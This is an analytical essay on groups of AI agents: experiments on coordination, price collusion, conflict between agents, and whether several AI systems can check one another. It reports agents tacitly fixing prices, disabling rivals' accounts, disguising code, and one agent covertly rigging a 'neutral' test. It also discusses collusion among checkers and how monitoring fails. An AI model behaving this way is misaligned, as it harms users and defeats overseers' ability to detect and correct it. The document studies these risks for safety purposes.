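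Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found many that the other missed. Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws with either method. A reader's summary on LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, gives 41 flaws found by the group, 14 by the independent agents and 3 by both.

Building something together is harder because one agent's mistake can spoil another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every game was bad, whichever model the agents used. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. A leader may therefore help more when agents are dividing up a known budget than when none of them knows what a good result looks like.

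The way agents worked together varied widely by model. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

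Anthropic treats agents' keeping to their own files as a failure to collaborate. An overseer might welcome this behaviour even if it hurts performance, because agents that rarely touch one another's work form loosely connected clusters, which make a large group easier to check.

Even groups of four agents have difficulty sharing information. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that nobody else knew, and together these favoured the better one. Anthropic ran this 400 times per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models managed only 17–36%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

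*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams of AI agents tended to average the views of experts and non-experts instead of giving the experts more weight, and that larger teams did this more. But this averaging also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

Telling agents to trust whoever disagrees could lead them to believe false reports. Anthropic tested for this mistake by giving one agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have identified the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A group that has to combine scattered facts and resist false ones needs a way to judge which messages to trust.

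### Collusion and conflict

Some groups cooperate well at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, buyers in such a market go to the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

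An overseer who read every message would have caught the agents that agreed on minimum prices, but not the ones that followed the public listings, because those agents sent no messages. To catch them, the overseer would have had to notice that prices stayed high and moved together. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, published by Microsoft, also reports that behaviour resembling collusion often arose without any instruction, and that existing safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent it.

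A group can also harm itself without any agreement among its members. When Anthropic's agents had to share a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get in first by automatically submitting requests about 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which also makes them weaker checks on one another.

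In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

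How the conflict ended depended on the model. In 98% of Mythos 5 runs, all three agents agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But agents running the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes locked out their rivals first and then reversed the lockout to make a truce.

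The experiment resembles Fearon's account of war in that the agents lacked information about each other. They mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and many stopped fighting once they understood the mistake. They also had no authority to appeal to until some of them asked a person to intervene.

Some truces were less fair than they looked. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which version of the program worked best and let the winner keep the project. One agent proposed tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language, Rust, and reminded itself in its written reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and gave up their original instructions. An overseer who read only the agents' messages to each other would have seen a reasonable compromise. The manipulation was visible in the agent's reasoning,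 but rival companies would probably not show each other their agents' reasoning.

### What organised groups can do

A well-organised group can also do very difficult work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer had checked at every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, but not in a form that a computer could check. Dozens of agents and one researcher produced the new proof in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which statements still needed a proof and how each one depended on others.

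A much larger group then did the same with simpler tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a proof in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Their proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one and took a third as many tokens to write.

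Anthropic gave the group 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved. It also chose the hierarchy, in which the lead divided up the work and the helpers carried it out. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 agents can prove a known result when given part of the route, but it doesn't show that they can find a new proof on their own.

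Both projects used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so people can trust the results without trusting the agents. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the September proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. A mathematician needs to confirm that the final statement expresses Fermat's theorem, but doesn't have to read millions of lines of code or know which agent wrote them.

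Organisation also matters in less explored areas of mathematics. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a collection of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a more elaborate organisation with separate phases solved 78%.

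The phased organisation had agents explore alternatives before a team checked each promising answer, so that they wouldn't settle on one line of reasoning too early. On 23 problems, the three percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 solutions. Its five extra solutions over the team of four could be partly luck, but its ten extra over independent agents are much harder to attribute to luck. Lattimer and colleagues also compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. The better structure depended on the task and gained up to 13 percentage points.

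Groups of agents seem to do best when they can divide the work and check progress automatically. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. People could test the compiler by having it build the core of the Linux operating system, which it did.

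Communication can help agents a great deal on some tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sharing a folder could match the number of unfamiliar puzzles solved by four times as many agents working independently. In another task, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human entry and 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent attempts. But the paper found that independent agents may do better when computing is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress.

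Without these advantages, several agents are often no better than one. The Decoder reported on 180 experiments by researchers at Google and MIT, in which using several agents changed performance by between −70% and +81%. Performance improved on tasks with parts that could be done in parallel and fell on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) tested six ways of organising several agents, and five scored between 2.56 and 11.29 points below a comparable single agent. Lin used GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models.

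It is still unclear whether teams of newer models outperform single agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares the two on a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four comparisons. A developer who wants better results may do just as well by letting one agent think for longer.

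### Success that people can't follow

The 1,000-agent proof shows that a group of agents can perform well while leaving a record that is very hard for people to follow. Its agents wrote about 2 billion tokens in little more than a day, or roughly 1.5 billion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read it all. The agents' interactions would be no easier to follow, because they could all read and write in the same database, which allowed up to 499,500 pairs to interact, compared with 999 if the helpers had dealt only with the lead.

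Anthropic therefore relied on machines to watch the group. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, another reviewed the agents' actions, and no agent had internet access. The proof checker couldn't replace these precautions, because it can show that a proof is correct but can't detect whether an agent tried to leave its sandbox or misled another agent along the way. If people only need to check the result, as with a proof, they can accept it from a group they don't understand. Checking the result isn't enough when a group runs a power grid, because the group's actions affect the city while it works.

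A group of agents that performs badly may still be fairly easy to understand. Paliskara and colleagues could explain many of the failures because they could tell whether an agent had a request in its context when it placed an order. They had this evidence because they controlled every agent and kept all the records. They were also explaining failures that had already happened, whereas a hospital would need to know that an agent was about to cancel someone's appointment.

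Few of these experiments test the abilities that overseers need, such as predicting what a group will do or noticing when a relationship changes. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most. The researchers had teams of 3 to 20 agents carry out long tasks in a fantasy game, traced which actions the final outcome depended on, and calculated how much of the team's effort had contributed to it. The best model completed only 52% of the tasks, though the researchers used smaller or older models. Their measure could help investigators trace an outcome to its causes, but real events, unlike the game, don't leave a complete record of what affected what.

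Overseers may not know which systems are in contact. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to a count by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Overseers who count only the links that designers intended can therefore greatly underestimate how many they have to monitor.

Testing agents individually doesn't show how they will behave as a group. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group need not share the safety properties of its members, and that developers' published evaluations rarely test groups. Paliskara and colleagues cite work on simulated companies in which teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but followed their intended values less closely. A company that looked only at results would probably choose the team and could miss its worse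 behaviour.

### What this says about far more capable systems

Experiments with today's agents are good evidence of what can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it will happen outside the laboratory. They show, for instance, that ordinary profit-seeking agents can keep prices high without exchanging a message, so monitoring messages will not always reveal collusion. But Anthropic's groups consisted mostly of copies of one Claude model in nearly identical situations. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to behave less uniformly, since they will have different histories and often different developers.

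The poor performance of today's groups is a weak reason to expect later groups to perform poorly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents combined scattered facts far better than groups of the other models Anthropic tested, and they nearly always ended their conflicts with a truce. An argument for a single powerful system that relies on groups performing poorly could therefore weaken with each new model. Anthropic cautions that intelligent or well-behaved agents don't automatically coordinate well, so the improvement may be uneven.

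Better coordination wouldn't necessarily make a group of agents easier to oversee. People can easily notice when two agents keep overwriting each other's work, but they may find no evidence that two agents have quietly reached an understanding. Better coordination could also help AI systems form the coalitions that worry Critch and Krueger. Whether it is desirable depends on whose interests the group serves and whether people can tell whose interests those are.

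The fixes may not carry over to more powerful systems either. In these experiments, people could impose a leader, block an order or stop the run, and the agents couldn't prevent it. Near-prepotent systems might get around such controls. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a peaceful result is less reassuring. Most runs lasted hours or a few days, too short to show how relationships among rival companies' systems would develop over years.

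Researchers could test the argument about legibility more directly by running isolated trials that add agents until overseers' predictions fail, especially if they repeated the trials with newer models and different communication rules. Accurate predictions in large groups that followed simple rules would count against the idea that the relationships are too complex to arrange safely. The case for limiting the number of very powerful systems would be much stronger if predictions failed in smaller groups with each new generation of models, even under the best rules anyone could devise.

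## Can several AI systems keep one another in check?

If one AI system runs a city's power grid, the city can ask it whether its plan for a heat wave is safe, but a flaw in the system that spoiled the plan may also spoil the answer. A second system could look for the flaw, suggest another plan, or cut off the first system if it malfunctioned. Critch and Krueger mention the hope that near-prepotent systems might keep one another in check this way, if people can manage the relationships among them.

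### What a second system adds

Checking a plan is often easier than making one. One system might need hours to find the best way to restore power after a storm, while another needs only seconds to simulate the plan and see whether it overloads a line. The checker can therefore be a simpler system that engineers understand better. It may also notice different problems. When Anthropic searched for security flaws in two ways, each search found flaws that the other missed.

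Conflicting advice helps even when nobody knows which system is right. If two systems recommend cutting power to different districts, the engineers learn that the choice is uncertain and can look into it before acting. They would not get that warning from a single confident recommendation.

Separate systems also make it easier to contain a fault. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post on research that the Foresight Institute would like to fund, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Under seL4, a program can reach a part of the computer's memory only with explicit permission, and designers give each program only the permissions its task requires. An attacker who takes over one program gains only that program's permissions. Engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation works, and autonomous machines protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, an American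 military research agency. A city could likewise let its forecasting program send forecasts but never open a breaker.

The post also argues that many organisations together will look harder for flaws than one would. Members of the public often find problems in newly released models that the developer's own testers missed.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to organise such checks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) prefers to think of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does one kind of task with limited time and resources. One service might design a transformer and another test the design. He objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own goals. Because some services would develop new ones, the collection could become as capable as any single agent.

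In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler describes how people could use such services for a large project:

- AI systems compete to propose plans and to criticise them.
- People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to point out problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

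Drexler notes that human organisations already work much like this. His design is a multi-delegate arrangement by the test of operational separation, even if a single developer builds every part. But it is slower and more expensive than giving the whole project to one agent, and a company losing business to faster rivals may be tempted to drop the critics.

### Who has to approve

Two systems may be safer or more dangerous than one, depending on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each wrongly approves a harmful act 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve the act, it goes ahead 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If either can approve it alone, it goes ahead 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), nearly twice the rate for a single system, because both must reject the act to stop it.

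Stricter rules also block more good acts. If each system wrongly rejects a good act 10% of the time as well, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful acts that go ahead | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two systems, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two systems, either can act | 19% | 1% |
| Three systems, two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three systems, all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

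Economists have studied the same choice in human organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two arrangements for screening projects. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, so a project needs two approvals. In a *polyarchy*, two firms decide independently, so a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at the other. If the screeners are equally good in both arrangements, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

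The two rules give different results only when the screeners disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether proposals with one approval and one rejection are worth carrying out on average. With the 10% error rates above, 18% of good acts and 18% of harmful acts get a split vote, so a split vote is no evidence of whether an act is good or harmful. If a harmful act does 100 times as much damage as a good act does good, acting on split votes does more good than harm on average only if fewer than about 1% of proposals are harmful. If the screeners disagree about an act that might kill everyone, people should almost always reject it.

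A rule between requiring one approval and requiring all of them can be better than either extreme. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the costs of both kinds of error and of each extra evaluation. In the table, requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error, which makes the rule attractive for ordinary decisions about the grid.

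Screeners may also change their standards to suit the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's earlier model, bureaus in a hierarchy are laxer than independent firms because each knows that the other checks too. If two AI checkers became laxer too, and each approved 20% of harmful acts, 4% would go ahead instead of 1%. This laxness is reasonable in the model because it lets more good projects through, but it means that overseers can't tell how safe the pair is by measuring each checker separately.

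Letting screeners choose their standards can even reverse the ranking. Sah and Stiglitz gave an example in which good and bad projects had equal stakes. When most projects were bad, the polyarchy earned more than the hierarchy because its firms raised their standards and rejected projects still got a second chance. This result depends on the equal stakes, so it gives little reason to let very powerful systems act alone.

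### The unilateralist's curse

When each of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the example of 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

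If each of *N* parties has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 10%, that chance is 41% for five parties and 88% for 20. Bostrom and colleagues also consider parties whose estimates of an act's value are correct on average but vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the act's true value is −1, each party has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and with four parties the chance that at least one will act is about 50%.

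Twenty unbiased AI systems that all sincerely tried to benefit humanity could still be more dangerous than one if each could release a new organism or technology on its own judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which parties become less willing to act alone when others could have acted and didn't. They can do this by discussing the act, deferring to a group decision, or raising their own standards. In one version of the model, a lone party should act whenever its estimate of the act's value is positive, but each of two parties should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for at least 1. Parties can apply these thresholds without communicating, as long as they know roughly how many others there are.

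Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If every party must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, so the group can block too many good actions. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, argues that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that they concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to applying the principle to every new idea. But history is a poor guide to acts that could end humanity, because nobody would have survived such an act to record it.

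Like the 20 countries, rival developers are usually subject to the curse, because no company needs another's approval to use its own AI system. Each new company adds a party that can act alone, whereas a checker added inside one company can be a party whose approval is required. Several systems therefore restrain one another only if someone has built in the restraint, for instance by making the grid's main breakers ignore any command that lacks two approvals. Otherwise, the other systems can only try to undo the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is irreversible.

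### When checkers miss the same faults

Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 0.1% if their misses are independent. But if half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data, all three will fail together whenever that cause is present. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The three checkers would then miss about 5% of faults, 50 times as many as if their misses were independent, and adding seven more with the same gap would leave the figure at about 5%.

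Comparing AI checkers two at a time may not reveal whether they all miss the same faults. Suppose each of three checkers misses 100 of 1,000 faults, and each pair has 50 misses in common. All three may be missing the same 50 faults, or each pair may share a different 50, in which case every fault is caught by at least one checker. Comparing pairs gives the same results in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of voting or choosing among these models could have solved the 17 problems, because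 none of the models had the right answer.

Many other measurements show that models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the wrong options. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models as checkers may therefore mean choosing ones that tend to make the same mistakes.

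Overlapping errors reduce the value of a large panel of AI systems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. If every pair has correlation *r*, averaging *N* models is worth as much as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Thirty of these small models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above about 1.7.

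The overlap was even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1. GPT-4o is an old model, but Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect better models to disagree more.

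A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A city could make better use of such a panel by having a person investigate when the models disagree, instead of letting the majority decide. That would take more of people's time, since 15 models may often disagree even when the majority is right.

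Using models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it may not do much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of openly available models on whether factual claims were true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. For two checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, this is 1% when *r* is 0, 3.3% when *r* is 0.26 and 4.2% when *r* is 0.36.

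The last two correlations come from one of Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, in which simple detectors read the models' internal computations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of detector it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate checkers made more difference than choosing unrelated ones.

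Overseers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each label both claims true, they must both be wrong about the same one. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently label the false claim true and its opposite false, which is the more worrying case.

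These figures probably don't carry over directly to a power grid. Test questions can be hard for everyone, including human experts, and a mistake in the answer key makes every model look wrong at once. The tests also measure factual mistakes, and systems with the same gap in their knowledge need not share a harmful goal. Still, multiplying checkers' error rates together is justified only if there is evidence that their errors are independent. The best evidence would come from planting many kinds of faults in the grid's plans and counting how many get past every checker.

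The most independent checks may be devices and programs that do not depend on a language model's training data, such as a breaker that trips at a fixed current, a customer's meter or a program that verifies proofs. They can check only what someone has defined precisely, so AI checkers remain useful for the rest.

Overlapping errors make similar systems worse checks on one another, but they also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If two systems each wrongly approve 10% of harmful acts and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, then 16.7% of those acts get approval from at least one system, compared with 19% if the errors are independent.

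### Competition between biased advisers

Advisers with different biases might be useful even if none of them is trustworthy. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatments but also favours its own company's drug. Only one company makes each drug, so the systems' biases oppose one another.

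Suppose two such systems each score a treatment by its benefit to the patient, plus 2 points if it uses their own company's drug. The first company's drug has a benefit of 5 and the second's has a benefit of 6. The first system scores the drugs 7 and 6, so it recommends the worse one. The second scores them 5 and 8. The average scores are 6 and 7, which rank the drugs correctly and differ by the right amount.

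Collina and colleagues' main assumption is a general form of this. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' scores, with no negative weights, matches the user's own scores to within a small error, apart from a constant. Geometrically, this means the user's values lie near the *convex hull* of the advisers' values. The assumption is more likely to hold when the advisers are more varied.

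If the doctor is choosing badly for lack of information, giving her that information would raise her score. Her score is a weighted average of the advisers' scores, so at least one adviser would also gain and therefore has a reason to tell her. Competition among the advisers works this way even if nobody knows the weights or calculates the average.

Collina and colleagues prove three results about the advisers' equilibrium, a situation in which no adviser can do better by changing its behaviour alone:

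- If a perfectly aligned adviser could have taught the user which action is best, she does as well with the competing advisers as she would have with that one.
- If she simply reports her honest beliefs and doesn't always pick the best option, she still does nearly as well. This requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could have taught her roughly how good each option is.
- If she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without those conditions on what she could have learned.

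They also tested whether the main assumption is realistic. In one experiment, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under an original prompt, which represented a person's values, and under up to 100 rewordings, which represented imperfect AI systems. The best weighted average of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found a similar result when they compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's answers. However, rewording a prompt introduces only mild differences, so the first experiment provides little evidence about systems whose goals are badly wrong.

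The proofs rely on several other conditions that may not hold for very powerful systems. Each adviser has to commit to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a fixed model, and the user has to know how each one behaves. The third result would fail if a model behaved differently when it detected a test, because the user might choose it for behaviour that it later drops. The user also has to keep the power to act, because advisers that could carry out their own plans would not need to persuade her.

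Biases that all the advisers share do not cancel. If every drug company profits when the doctor prescribes any drug instead of rest, each average will be biased towards drugs over rest. Similarly, if every AI adviser would benefit from having more control over the grid, the city can't expect competition to reveal the reasons against giving them that control.

Finally, the equilibrium accounts only for what one adviser can gain by acting alone. The proofs don't rule out that advisers might all do better at the user's expense by agreeing to act together.

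### Would the systems collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field's first research institute, MIRI, thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems would make agreements with one another. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In his view, they could trust one another's promises because they could predict one another's behaviour by reasoning about one another's code. People couldn't do this reliably, so the agreements would exclude them.

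Yudkowsky concludes that a group of AI systems can probably behave as a single agent. Suppose people ask one system to check another's designs, and the two secretly want different things. The designer could promise the checker a large share of the gains from a harmful design. The checker would then have a reason to approve the design, even though it doesn't care about the designer's goal.

AI systems with opposed goals may still cooperate. Two systems that want the same resources for different purposes are rivals, but each may prefer getting half of the resources to being shut down. They would have no reason to cooperate only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, and it is hard to give two systems perfectly opposed goals.

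Drexler answers that people can design groups in which collusion is likely to fail. He first argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if it can succeed without everyone's participation. Designers can reverse each condition. They can use many critics with different training and opposing tasks, any one of which can expose a harmful plan, and restrict which systems can communicate. They can also use fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so that systems can't reward each other later for cooperating.

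Drexler adds that good engineering favours most of these choices anyway, because varied critics find more errors, and sparse connections make a system more dependable. He concludes that people could get help with safety problems from superintelligent systems they don't trust.

Economists study collusion by asking what each party stands to gain. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole considers an owner who employs a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker wants to hide, and can conceal it but not forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor to stay silent, up to the amount that hiding the evidence is worth to the worker. To prevent collusion, the owner must reward the supervisor for reporting the evidence by at least as much as the worker's best offer.

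The same reasoning applies to a group of AI checkers, if they respond to incentives. Suppose a checker gets 10 points for reporting a harmful plan. If it stays silent, it gains 100 points if all the others stay silent too, but loses 50 if any of them reports. Staying silent then scores better on average only if the chance that all the others stay silent is above 40%. With two others that are each 90% likely to stay silent, that chance is 81%, so the checker does better by colluding. With ten others, it is 35%, so the checker does better by reporting. This supports Drexler's advice to use many critics.

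The result depends heavily on how much the systems would gain by colluding. If successful collusion is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, staying silent is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above about 6%, and overseers need 28 other checkers to make reporting the better choice. If the systems could gain control of the world's resources, people may have no reward or penalty large enough to outweigh that. Checks based on incentives are therefore most reliable for limited tasks, where the systems would gain little from successful collusion.

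The calculation also treats the checkers' decisions as independent. If the checkers are copies of one model and one would stay silent, the rest probably would too, so their number hardly matters. Yudkowsky's argument implies the same problem even for systems with very different training, because systems that can predict one another accurately can each be nearly certain that the others will stay silent.

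Drexler and Yudkowsky are largely talking about different groups. Drexler argues that people can build some groups that don't collude, while Yudkowsky argues that groups of sufficiently intelligent systems will collude. Both could be right about systems of moderate ability, and no experiment with today's models can show how superintelligent ones would behave. Many of today's groups are also far from Drexler's design, because they consist of copies of one model that share a database and work together for days. Restricting their messages may not be enough to prevent collusion, since Anthropic's sellers kept prices high just by watching public listings.

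Drexler's conditions are also hard to impose on systems that belong to rival companies. A single developer can bar its critics from exchanging messages or learning what happened to their last report, but nobody can impose this on everyone on the open internet. The best setting for mutual checking may therefore be a group of separate systems under one authority, which is close to what some supporters of a single powerful system have in mind.

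Adding critics makes a group of AI systems harder to corrupt but also harder to follow. Overseers can limit the added complexity by having the critics report only to people, which also makes collusion more difficult. However, critics who can't talk to one another can't combine their evidence, so they may miss a fault that none of them could recognise alone.

Overseers can test a panel by planting harmful plans whose faults they know the critics can find. A critic that stays silent about such a plan may be careless or colluding, and in either case the overseers should stop relying on it. The test works only if the critics can't tell planted plans from real ones.

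## Can one AI system serve people who disagree?

A panel of critics can warn a city that a plan would overload a power line, but it can't settle whether the city should protect homes or factories in a shortage, because people who fully understand the plan may still want different things. This matters for the single-system default because one very powerful AI system would have to serve many people at once. Critch and Krueger say that humanity should not build such a system if serving that many people proves too difficult.

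To share one system, people have to decide whose instructions count, how the system should combine conflicting aims, and who can stop it.

### Whose instructions count?

The power grid from the earlier examples has four owners: the city, two towns and a private company. Their customers own no part of the grid, but they suffer most in a blackout. Mathematical theories of group choice can't settle whether the customers should have a say, because those theories take as given a list of people whose wishes count.

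Today's language models have trouble even when somebody has already written the list. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that training data normally puts every instruction under a single "user" role, so a model has no built-in way to tell several people apart. They tested 26 models as assistants to groups of simulated colleagues. In one test, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. In another, the assistant guards a salary database that only some colleagues may see, and others falsely claim to have permission. In a third, it must schedule a meeting for people who reveal their availability gradually.

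Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when instructions conflicted. They also leaked more private information as conversations went on, and some scheduled a meeting before they had collected everyone's constraints.

The researchers fixed the rules of each test beforehand. In the first, higher-ranking colleagues took priority; in the second, only authorised colleagues could see the salaries; and in the third, the meeting had to suit everyone who needed to attend. The tests therefore measured whether models follow known rules. The grid's owners have no such rules until they negotiate them. Yang and colleagues warn that without rules, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or most often.

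A committee could instruct the system on everyone's behalf. Since its members can't spell out every detail, Critch and Krueger suggest that the system might predict what they would decide if they met for longer. But the members also need to discuss the system in private. Someone who suspects that it is dangerous may not dare to propose shutting it down if it could find out and prepare. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that these two aims conflict, because a system that can predict a committee's decisions may also be able to guess what the members say in private.

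### Adding up what people want

The best-known theory of how to combine conflicting aims comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts with people whose choices under risk are consistent, so that each acts as if maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. He makes two further assumptions:

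- The group's choices are consistent in the same way.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

Suppose the grid's system has three plans for a heat wave. Plan A is worth 10 points to the city and 2 to the towns, plan B is worth 7 to each, and plan C is worth 2 to the city and 10 to the towns. The system chooses plan B if it gives the city and the towns equal weight, and plan A if it gives the city more than 62.5% of the weight.

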